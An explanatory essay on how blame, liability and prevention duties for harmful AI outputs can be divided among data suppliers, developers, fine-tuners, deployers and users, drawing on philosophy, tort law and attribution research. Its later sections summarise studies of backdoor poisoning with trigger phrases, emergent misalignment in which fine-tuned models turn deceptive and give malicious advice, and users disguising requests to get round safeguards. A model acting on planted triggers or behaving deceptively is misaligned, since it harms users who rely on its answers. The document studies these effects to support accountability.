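# Apportioning blame for harmful AI outputs among data, developer, deployer and user

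## How a harmful output comes about and what responsibility for it means

A generative AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large number of examples and then produces new text, images or other material. Some of this material does harm, such as a wrong dose of a medicine or a false accusation against a real person. The content of a harmful output depends on what strangers posted online, which of those posts a company chose for training, how that company (and perhaps another) trained the model, what settings the business offering it to the public chose, and what the user typed. No one person writes the output directly, so apportioning blame means working out which of these people and organisations are responsible for the harm, and to what degree. Philosophers call the difficulty of doing this the problem of many hands.

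### From raw data to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for policymakers, describes six stages in making a general-purpose AI system. The stages overlap because developers go back and forth between training and testing. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

The process starts with data suppliers, the people and organisations whose material a model learns from. They include a publisher that licenses its archive, a prankster who plants false text for a model to learn from, and someone who writes a forum post, probably without having a model in mind. The developer is the organisation that chooses among this material and trains the general-purpose model on it. Before training, its staff and data workers gather text from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out harmful passages. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global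 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers have evidence that the way a developer curates its data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do, though experiments on the question can be expensive, slow and prone to error. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, attributes significant indirect influence to data suppliers as well, even those with no direct involvement in the models.

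In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections, called weights. The model learns what to produce about medicines or cleaning fluids from these examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so most businesses start from someone else's model.

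The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or with rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. The developer does much of this itself, but another company can also retrain the finished model, say on legal documents or for a friendlier tone, which makes that company a modifier. Fine-tuning can cost far less than pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reported figure of about $10,000 for one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, excluding the cost of pretraining.

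A model is only one part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. The deployer is the business that offers the model to users. It writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation and that users normally do not see. It also chooses the audience and decides whether to run filters that block dangerous questions or answers. The user then types a prompt, and the model produces its output in response to both the prompt and the deployer's instructions.

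After release, developers and deployers collect complaints, track performance and make changes. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that model companies update weights, safety layers and system prompts, while deployers alter the documents and instructions they supply. The system a regulator inspects may therefore not be the one running the following week, and anyone explaining a harmful answer must first establish which version gave it. The developer holds the evaluation reports, the modifier holds the fine-tuning records, and whoever built the product holds the application logs.

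One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, and it holds both roles in a lawsuit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The plaintiff's side alleges that the chatbot's advice on mental health treatment broke California law. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes the simplest arrangement as one in which a deployer fine-tunes a system before offering it, which would make the deployer a modifier as well.

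The names for the parties are not settled either, so it is safer to identify a party by what it did than by its label. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, complain that the Act's "deployer" is the party most people would call the user. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, coded 9,001 recorded AI incidents by the provider and the deployer of the system involved, but did not link incidents to the makers of components such as general-purpose models. Counting those makers would not have changed their findings, which concern company disclosures to investors. The omission would matter much more to someone tracing blame, because the record would leave out the developer of the underlying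 model.

### The cleaning-product case

In a hypothetical case, a household goods shop runs a chat assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she can mix two cleaning products, and the assistant says she can. When she mixes them at home, they give off a toxic gas that injures her and a neighbour who has never used the assistant.

Several parties contributed to the harmful answer, though none of them wanted anyone to get hurt. Forum posts in the training data wrongly stated that the two products were safe together. The developer trained its model on those posts without correcting the error. A modifier then trained the model to sound confident, so the answer expressed no doubt. The shop had switched off a safety filter, and the customer had told the assistant to skip warnings.

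In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched a recipe bot that suggested meals from ingredients users typed in. Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) reported that when the political commentator Liam Hehir entered water, bleach and ammonia, the bot returned a recipe for "aromatic water mix" that would have produced toxic gas. TRT World reported that the bot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so the developer and the deployer were different firms.

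The supermarket chain had disowned the recipes in advance through a website disclaimer, which restricted the bot to adults and warned that no human had reviewed the recipes. Its spokesman blamed "a small minority" of users, according to Next Nature, but the chain also accepted the job of repair, promising to "keep fine-tuning" the tool, as NZ Herald reported. Hehir had expected some protection or warning, but told Newshub that people should not be too harsh on the supermarket.

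### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Those positions are compatible, because the word "responsible" has more than one sense. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg each tried to catalogue its senses in the 1960s (Gardner, 2008, *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*). *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from Hart's list and keeps four senses for AI: having caused an event, deserving blame for it, being legally liable for it, and having a role with duties attached. The last sense covers future duties as well as past ones, including preventing a repeat after an accident. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and machines, puts it as a question: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?"

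In the cleaning-product case, nearly everyone involved caused the injury. Porter and colleagues require only that a party be a cause, not the sole or most important one, so the forum writers qualify alongside the developer, the modifier, the shop and the customer. The model is also a cause, but it bears no further responsibility because it is not a legal person and, in their view, cannot choose to act otherwise.

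Blame, in the sense of moral criticism for a faulty part in the harm, applies to fewer of them. A party is blameworthy only if it helped cause the harm, had a practical choice, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of some duty or standard of care towards others. A man who misremembered his chemistry when he wrote one of the forum posts years ago may have been careless, but he could hardly have foreseen that a shop's AI assistant would repeat his mistake to a customer with the bottles in front of her. The shop manager who switched off the filter is more open to blame, because such filters are meant to stop dangerous answers and she could have left it on.

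Someone who did nothing wrong can still owe compensation. Suppose that a junior employee switched the filter off although the shop's owners had taken every care. Under vicarious liability, an employer can have to pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The two positions seem easy to reconcile, since somebody's act must have caused the harm but the person who pays need not be the person who acted.

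The man who wrote the post cannot prevent a repeat, because he cannot remove the post from a model that has already learned from it. The shop can restore its filter, but that protects only the shop's own customers. Only the developer can correct the general-purpose model, and with it the answers that other businesses pass on to their customers. That is a reason to give the developer the job of preventing a repeat, even if one thinks it blameless for missing a few bad posts among billions of examples. Porter and colleagues propose that such a task should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the party's means, and compatible with the party's other duties.

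They reach a similar range of answers in a hypothetical case. A crewless cargo ship loses its link to the operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Salt has built up on its cameras, the collision-avoidance software fails to classify another vessel in time, and several seafarers die in the collision. The operator's failure to steer is one of the causes, but the operator is not to blame for it because steering was impossible without the link. A failure to radio a warning might be different. The ship's owner probably could have foreseen what neglecting the cameras might lead to. In their account, the ship's manufacturer loses the claim for damages.

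Confusing the different senses of responsibility tends to hurt whoever was closest to the accident. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the legal consequences of a whole system's failure. Their real-world example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

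### Cause, fault and strict liability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as the standard test of causation in English-speaking legal systems. A court asks whether the victim would have suffered the same harm if the defendant had not acted as he did. If she would not have, the act is a but-for cause. One harm can have many such causes. If the developer had corrected the error, the assistant would presumably have given the right answer. If the filter had been on and had caught this answer, the customer would not have seen it. Each omission can pass the test, and passing it does not make one party more important than another.

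The but-for test can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose the false claim appeared in 2,000 forum posts, any 100 of which would have been enough to teach it to the model. Removing one post would change nothing, so under this test none of the writers caused the harm. Porter and colleagues prefer a test that avoids this result, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any 100 of the posts, together with the other conditions for the injury, are enough to produce the harm, but 99 are not, so each post in the set counts as a cause. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, and notes that an English court may also ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage even if it was not by itself a but-for cause.

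Causation alone rarely settles who pays. Courts also require that the link between act and harm not be too remote, and they usually require fault, which means falling short of the care that a party owed. Under strict liability, they do not require fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) illustrates the difference with driving and blasting. A driver has a duty not to injure people by driving carelessly, so he has not broken it if he hits someone while driving with reasonable care. Someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure people by blasting at all, so he must pay for an injury however careful he was. In the cleaning-product case, the shop would pay under a fault rule only if a reasonable shop would have kept the filter on. Under strict liability, it would pay even if it had been careful, because the injury came from its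 assistant.

Legal fault also differs from blame. Courts judge defendants by what a reasonable person would have done, even if the particular defendant could not have done it. If the shop is a family business whose owner sincerely tried and failed to understand the filter settings, she can be legally at fault and still deserve little or no moral criticism.

The two victims are also in different positions. The customer asked for answers without warnings, and a developer or deployer may hold that against her. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the Taskforce's view that contributory negligence, meaning carelessness that helped cause the harm, can give a partial defence. The neighbour typed nothing and agreed to no terms of use. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which the victims of AI harms were often third parties like him, groups or society at large rather than the system's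 users.

A case like this raises two questions. The first is which of the five contributors deserve blame, which of them owe money to the customer and the neighbour, and in what proportions. The second is which way of assigning responsibility makes models safer, and in particular which gives those closer to the model's training the most reason to find and correct errors before release. The two questions may have different answers. It could be fair to charge the whole loss to the shop that switched off its filter, but the developer might then have little reason to correct a mistake that every other shop using the model has inherited.

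## The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, observed that many officials contribute to a government policy in different ways, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or by blaming everyone, and he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may know nothing about the harmful decision, and blaming the whole department treats a clerk who objected to it the same as one who signed it. Thompson preferred to judge each official by whether they had helped to cause the outcome and had acted freely and knowingly.

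### From government to machine learning

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. She described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were excusing errors as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer, and letting software companies disclaim responsibility for their products in terms of service. She compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which helps cause a death but intends nothing.

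*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning has made these barriers higher. Developers often build on a pretrained model that is itself the work of many hands. A bias can enter when one team chooses the data and grow when another team chooses among the trained models. The "bug" excuse has also become more plausible, because every statistical system makes some mistakes. If a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, its developer can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected errors. However, better debugging tools can make a mistake that once seemed inevitable a sign of careless work. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through reused models as a technical challenge that researchers can address.

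Tracing helps only if there is a culprit to find. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors say the problem occurs when a collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of its individual members can. A teaching case in TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* resembles the cleaning-product case. A new material becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder, and a cleaner dies of cancer. The actions of four people led to the death, but the course concludes that none of them is responsible, on the grounds that nobody can identify a single responsible person when several are involved. Being unable to identify a responsible person is different from there being none. Thorough investigators might identify a culprit whom the number of participants had hidden, but if all four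 acted reasonably, they would find nobody to blame.

Andreas Matthias described a separate difficulty in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns its own behavior, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does. Blaming them then seems unfair, and the machine itself cannot deserve blame. An inventor working alone could face this gap, while five hundred programmers who wrote every rule of a conventional program would not, even if it was hard to find who made a mistake. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes many of today's gaps to the number of people involved, not to any moral agency in the machine. That seems right for the cleaning-product case, because although nobody programmed the model to call the mixture safe, it learned that answer from a mistake that some people made and others could have caught.

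### The argument that nobody is to blame

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A party deserves blame for a harm only if it had both knowledge of what would cause the harm and control over it.
2. No single party had both knowledge of the harmful output and control over it.
3. A group deserves blame only through its members.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame.

The cleaning-product case seems to fit this problem. The man who wrote one of the forum posts knew what it said but had no control over the model. The developer controlled the training but had never read his post. The modifier controlled the assistant's tone and knew nothing about the chemistry. The shop manager could have left the filter on, but she did not know which error it would catch. The customer held the bottles and had asked because she did not know whether they were safe to mix.

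The sceptic demands more knowledge than blame requires. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In one of his examples, an oil company's drilling team neglects safety procedures. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that particular lapse, if he should have known that such lapses become more likely when workers have strong incentives to finish quickly. Similarly, the developer could have known that the internet contains false safety advice without reading the forum post, and the manager could have understood what a safety filter is for without knowing any chemistry.

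This reply has a limit, because every harm is foreseeable if described broadly enough. All developers know that their models will sometimes be wrong, and if that were enough for blame, every error would be careless. The risk has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, a developer who knows that a model may repeat false claims about household chemicals can test its answers on that subject.

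Complete control is also too much to require. A driver can control his speed, even though he cannot control whether a child runs into the road. Thompson argues that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted that the companies spend more on safety. Similarly, the shop could decide whether to run the filter, even though it could not retrain the model.

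A developer might add that if it had not supplied the model, a competitor would have offered one trained on the same posts. Thompson answers that if this excuse worked for one party, it would work for every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible even though one of them had acted.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues more generally against blaming only the model. Every model depends on people who produced its data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safety tests. He compares a trained model to the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which still slows drivers as an engineer intended after the engineer has gone home. When people say that a model "went rogue", they blame the model and overlook those who shaped it.

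A chain of human choices always remains, but those choices may not be faults. All four people in the Delft case may have chosen reasonably. Singhal himself accepts that training sometimes produces behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated. He would hold people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, and some people in the chain had little of any of these. The chain is therefore a list of people to question. In the cleaning-product case, the developer would have a poor defence if it had never tested the model on common household chemicals.

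### Companies and accomplices

Badly run companies are a problem for the claim that groups deserve blame only through their members. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and sank, killing nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found failures in monitoring, design and safety procedures, and ships had sailed with open doors before. Prosecutors charged seven employees with manslaughter, but the case failed because communication inside the company was so poor that they could not prove the defendants knew about the earlier incidents. If a company could be blamed only through what its members knew, it could protect itself by keeping them ignorant.

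One reply is that the managers who let communication become so poor were at fault, so individuals are to blame after all. Thompson doubts that much depends on the dispute. Society can fine or condemn an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent, and its members will feel the consequences either way. He objects only to blaming the organisation alone, because that treats all its members alike regardless of what they did.

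A developer can be at fault in the same way as the ferry company. One team might remove duplicate texts and another might test for dangerous weapons advice, while nobody is assigned to check answers about cleaning products. But the developer, the modifier, the shop and the customer do not belong to one organisation. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises this difficulty for automated cars, which often come from networks of firms with no clear hierarchy. The forum writers are even less like an organisation, since most of them have never met. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* considers whether a whole language community might be responsible for a bias that an algorithm takes from its language. The paper regards such collective responsibility as controversial, and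 holding a community responsible would do little to help the injured customer.

Theories of complicity can connect people in separate organisations. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds people accountable for harm that others do if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, in which each airman's contribution was marginal. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), require a knowing contribution to someone else's wrong. In their view, the degree of complicity depends on factors such as how bad the wrong was, how essential the contribution was and how much the contributor knew.

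Neither theory fits the cleaning-product case easily, because the developer and the shop were working together to sell household goods, not to injure anyone. The developer could still be complicit in the shop's carelessness if it kept supplying businesses that it knew routinely switched the filter off. Complicity is more relevant when the user means harm. If a man asked the assistant for a toxic gas recipe and used it on his neighbour, a developer that had released the model knowing that it gave out such recipes would have knowingly contributed to his crime, although his free choice may reduce the developer's responsibility.

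Some harms will still be far greater than all the individual errors seem to warrant, as Thompson says of oil spills and financial crises. He proposes appointing people to look for structural defects and correct them, or at least recommend corrections, though he notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more people. They must know the organisation well and be independent of it, two requirements that conflict. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear that they are to blame for the next failure.

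*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* goes further, proposing that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to them. Suppose the developer, the modifier and the shop named one of the shop's employees as responsible for the assistant's safety. If she couldn't demand changes to the model, the assignment would be unfair, because she would be there to take the blame, much like the safety driver in the Uber crash.

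### Whether blame is a fixed sum

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that a person's responsibility for a harm does not shrink merely because other people are responsible too. He rejected the idea, which the phrase "apportioning blame" suggests, that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that more for the deployer means less for the developer.

Suppose the customer consults two assistants, run by two equally careless companies. Both say the products are safe together, and either answer alone would have persuaded her. If only one company had been involved, it would have been fully responsible for misleading her. A second company's carelessness does not seem to be a good reason to halve that responsibility.

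Philosophers disagree about a variation on this case in which a more cautious customer will mix the products only if two sources agree. Zimmerman would still not reduce either company's responsibility, because every cause needs other conditions to have its effect. On the opposing view, each company is less responsible for the injury, because its answer was only part of the cause. That reduction would be the same if the second source were an innocent misprint on a bottle, so it does not depend on the other company's guilt. The first company may also deserve as much blame as before, since it was just as careless.

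Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If the neighbour's injuries cost him $10,000, the payments he receives should add up to $10,000, so the more the shop pays, the less remains for the developer. Courts therefore need a way to measure each party's share. But charging the shop 70% of the loss does not show that the developer deserves little blame, and the developer cannot clear itself by proving that the shop was reckless.

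### How people assign blame in experiments

In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments on cars in which a human and a machine shared control. Participants read about fatal accidents and assigned blame to each driver. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

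People who publish AI-generated text also seem to get little relief from blame. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argued that using AI makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standard for blame unchanged. Credit requires effort or skill, which the user may not have supplied, while carelessness is enough for blame.

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested how 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore assign credit and blame. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post without AI, with a standard language model or with a model fine-tuned on Robin's own writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit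 or blame from 0 to 100.

Using a standard model lowered Robin's credit for a useful post by about 19 points in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China, but it did not lower the blame for a harmful one. In the US and China, blame with either kind of model did not differ significantly from blame without AI, while in the UK it was 11 to 13 points higher with AI. A programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison in Singapore.

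These results are relevant to the idea that blame is a fixed sum, because the researchers labelled the top of the scale "all of it". If participants had treated blame as a fixed amount and counted the model or its maker as another culprit, they should have blamed Robin less when Robin used AI. But they rated only Robin, so the experiment cannot show how much they would have blamed the company behind the model.

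In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants examples of manipulative chatbot answers and asked who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When a chatbot gave academic references that appeared to be invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. When a chatbot flattered the user excessively, 6 blamed the user, and one participant said users "just blindly trust" the system. Some thought several parties shared responsibility, and one felt a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area".

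The sample was small and mostly young, and the examples involved manipulation, not physical injury, so the proportions may not hold for a case like the customer's. Still, notably many participants blamed the model, which cannot compensate anyone or decide to do better. The way a company describes its product may encourage this, though the description makes no difference to how carefully the developer trained the model. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that people who saw an AI system as more humanlike allocated responsibility differently, and that calling the system an agent or a tool changed how humanlike it seemed.

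## Tracing a harmful output to data, fine-tuning, configuration or prompt

An investigator can find out which stage produced a harmful output by changing one stage at a time and checking whether the output changes. This turns the but-for test into an experiment. In the cleaning-product case, she could put the customer's question to the assistant again, once with the safety filter on, once without the request to skip warnings, and once with the developer's original model in place of the modifier's confident version. Those tests are easy to run, but testing the forum posts is much harder because it would mean training a new model without them.

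A single rerun proves little because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. The investigator has to ask each version the question many times and compare how often it gives the dangerous answer. Suppose the assistant calls the mixture safe in 30 out of 100 trials with the modifier's version and in 3 out of 100 with the original. The modifier's training made the mistake ten times as likely, but the original model might still have given this particular customer the same wrong answer.

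### Changing the configuration or the prompt

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. A faulty system prompt is relatively easy to identify as the cause of an output, because it is a short text that people can read and changes to it take effect at once. But outsiders still had to rely on xAI's account.

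A harmful output can also depend on the user's wording, since some users deliberately phrase requests to get round a model's safeguards. An investigator can test this by making the same request plainly. If the model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one, the disguise was a but-for cause of the output. If the model answers both, the disguise made no difference to the output, though it may still show what the user intended.

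### Changing the training data

Researchers can test the effect of training data on models small enough to train repeatedly. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialised terms the researchers had compiled. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase.

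On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35% (guessing would give about 25%). On a harder version that kept the models from comparing the possible answers side by side, the score fell from 36% to 24%, roughly the level of guessing. The average score on general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. Since the models differed in little besides the documents, the missing documents best explain the gap in knowledge about these weapons.

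The experiment measured knowledge rather than injuries. Its subject also has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas the false forum posts would be harder to filter out because true and false advice about bleach use the same everyday words. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace dangerous knowledge with falsehoods by having another AI model rewrite biology papers with errors in them and mixing the results into the training text. Surprisingly, this did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the scattered errors never added up to a coherent false belief. Finding false posts in a developer's training data is therefore not enough to prove that the model learned its mistake from them.

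A very small amount of training text can have a large effect on a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents in the training text, each made up of an ordinary passage, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

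A supplier's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to its influence. However, the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training text, so no other document contradicted what the model learned from it. By contrast, many correct warnings online contradict a false claim about cleaning products. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

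### Changing the fine-tuning

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws that nobody had requested. The models went on to give malicious advice and behave deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational comparison suggests that the models learned from the assistant's apparent bad faith, and not just from the flawed code.

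In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with subtly harmful advice on medicine, law and security. They fine-tuned each of four open models on 5,400 pieces of bad advice, and another copy on harmless advice from the same field. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. The copies trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the field, while the others did so less than 1% of the time. Another AI model judged the answers, and there were only eight questions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

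These experiments show that a company that fine-tunes a model for one purpose can change its behavior in areas the company never considered or tested. If the investigator found that the modifier's version of the household assistant gave dangerous advice and the original did not, the modifier would not be excused just because its examples never mentioned chemicals.

### How training data attribution works

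Comparing whole models can show that a stage mattered, but not which forum post or fine-tuning example caused the output. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a particular behaviour.

The ideal way to test whether a training example contributed to a harmful output is to retrain the model without that example and see whether the output changes. Testing each of a billion examples this way would take a billion training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a method called datamodels that requires fewer runs. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and use statistics to estimate how much the presence of each example affects the output. This still takes far too much computation for a leading model.

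Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the harmful answer and calculate how small changes to each of the model's weights would make it more or less likely.
2. Take a training example and calculate how training on it would change each weight.
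3. Compare the two. If training on the example moves the weights in directions that make the harmful answer more likely, the example gets a positive score.

In symbols, the influence of an example z on a behaviour φ is

influence(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ for its error on the example. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The matrix H describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change, and so how strongly the rest of the data resists a push in any direction. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the error.

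For example, suppose a model has only two weights and we ignore H. If the gradient of the harmful answer is (2, 1), increasing either weight makes that answer more likely. A forum post with an error gradient of (−3, 0) has an influence of −(2 × −3 + 1 × 0) = 6. Training on the post raises the first weight, which makes the harmful answer more likely. A safety leaflet with an error gradient of (0, 4) has an influence of −4, so training on it makes the answer less likely.

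H has a row and a column for each weight, so it can't be calculated directly for real models, which have billions of weights. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that made influence functions practical for language models of this size. Another method, TracIn, leaves H out and adds up the agreement between gradients at several points saved during training. Barez and colleagues warn that errors in these approximations can build up over training, and that the results vary between training runs because of random factors such as data order.

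A different approach compares the model's internal states. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, record two things for the harmful exchange and every training example: the model's internal activity at the end of the question, and the change in that activity that would make the model start the given answer. They then rank the training examples by their similarity to the harmful exchange. On a model with seven billion weights, this took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for ordinary influence functions.

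The simplest method is to look for matching text. OLMoTrace, for example, finds passages that an output shares word for word with the training data. Such a search might turn up forum posts containing a sentence from the assistant's answer, but it would miss a post that made the same false claim in other words. A match also does not prove that the model would have answered differently without the post. Influence functions can pick up less obvious connections. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model had to translate an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The method picked out a bilingual text about a singer's career, presumably because that text had helped the model learn to translate.

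### How often attribution succeeds

Li and colleagues tested their method on a problem much like the cleaning-product case. They fine-tuned models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 containing a factual error, such as giving silver the chemical symbol for sodium. The models repeated the error in 78% to 87% of test questions. Of the 100 examples their method ranked as most responsible, 88% to 98% were planted, compared with 28% to 43% for ordinary influence functions. In another test, 5% of the data were planted examples containing a secret trigger. Of the 100 examples that influence functions ranked highest, only 3% to 5% were planted, no better than choosing at random.

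The high success rate comes from conditions that favour the investigator. The researchers planted the errors, which were nearly identical, and the largest dataset had only 5,000 examples. A simple text search for the wrong symbol would probably have found many of the errors too.

Attribution is harder when the harmful output looks nothing like its cause. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to link the insecure code from Betley's experiment to the unrelated harmful answers it produced. They scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60% of the time in one model and 87% of the time in another, compared with 50% by chance. An error rate of 13% to 40% is far too high to justify blaming the person who wrote any particular example.

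Scores like these can still help clean up data in bulk. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 examples from a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour and removed the worst 20%. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safeguards. Many of the removed examples looked innocent, including arithmetic problems told as stories and records of software tools failing. Their writers may have helped cause harm without being at fault, since nobody reading them would have seen any danger.

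The best check on an attribution method is to remove the examples it identifies and retrain. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a model fine-tuned on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores reduced the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The researchers trained 12 models for each comparison, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

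The scores were therefore informative, but even the right 20% of the data accounted for only about five of every 45 misaligned answers. About 5% of the examples, chosen at random, were enough to produce roughly the full effect. So, as with the 2,000 forum posts, no single writer's contribution passes the but-for test, and better measurements would not change that.

Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed from model to model. Scores calculated on one model helped somewhat to filter data for another, but less than the second model's own scores did. Someone investigating a commercial model from outside could therefore identify the wrong examples by testing a public model in its place.

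Some researchers try to explain why an example mattered as well as how much. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, built a simplified account of when a model refuses a request, based on 75 internal features such as one that responds to stereotypes about protected groups. They estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change this account. Many examples affected features they were not supposed to affect, and retraining without the examples whose main effect was unintended improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But the simplified account correctly predicted whether the model would refuse only 64% to 70% of the time. On one set of prompts, its accuracy was 1.6 points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

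### When the model generates its own training material

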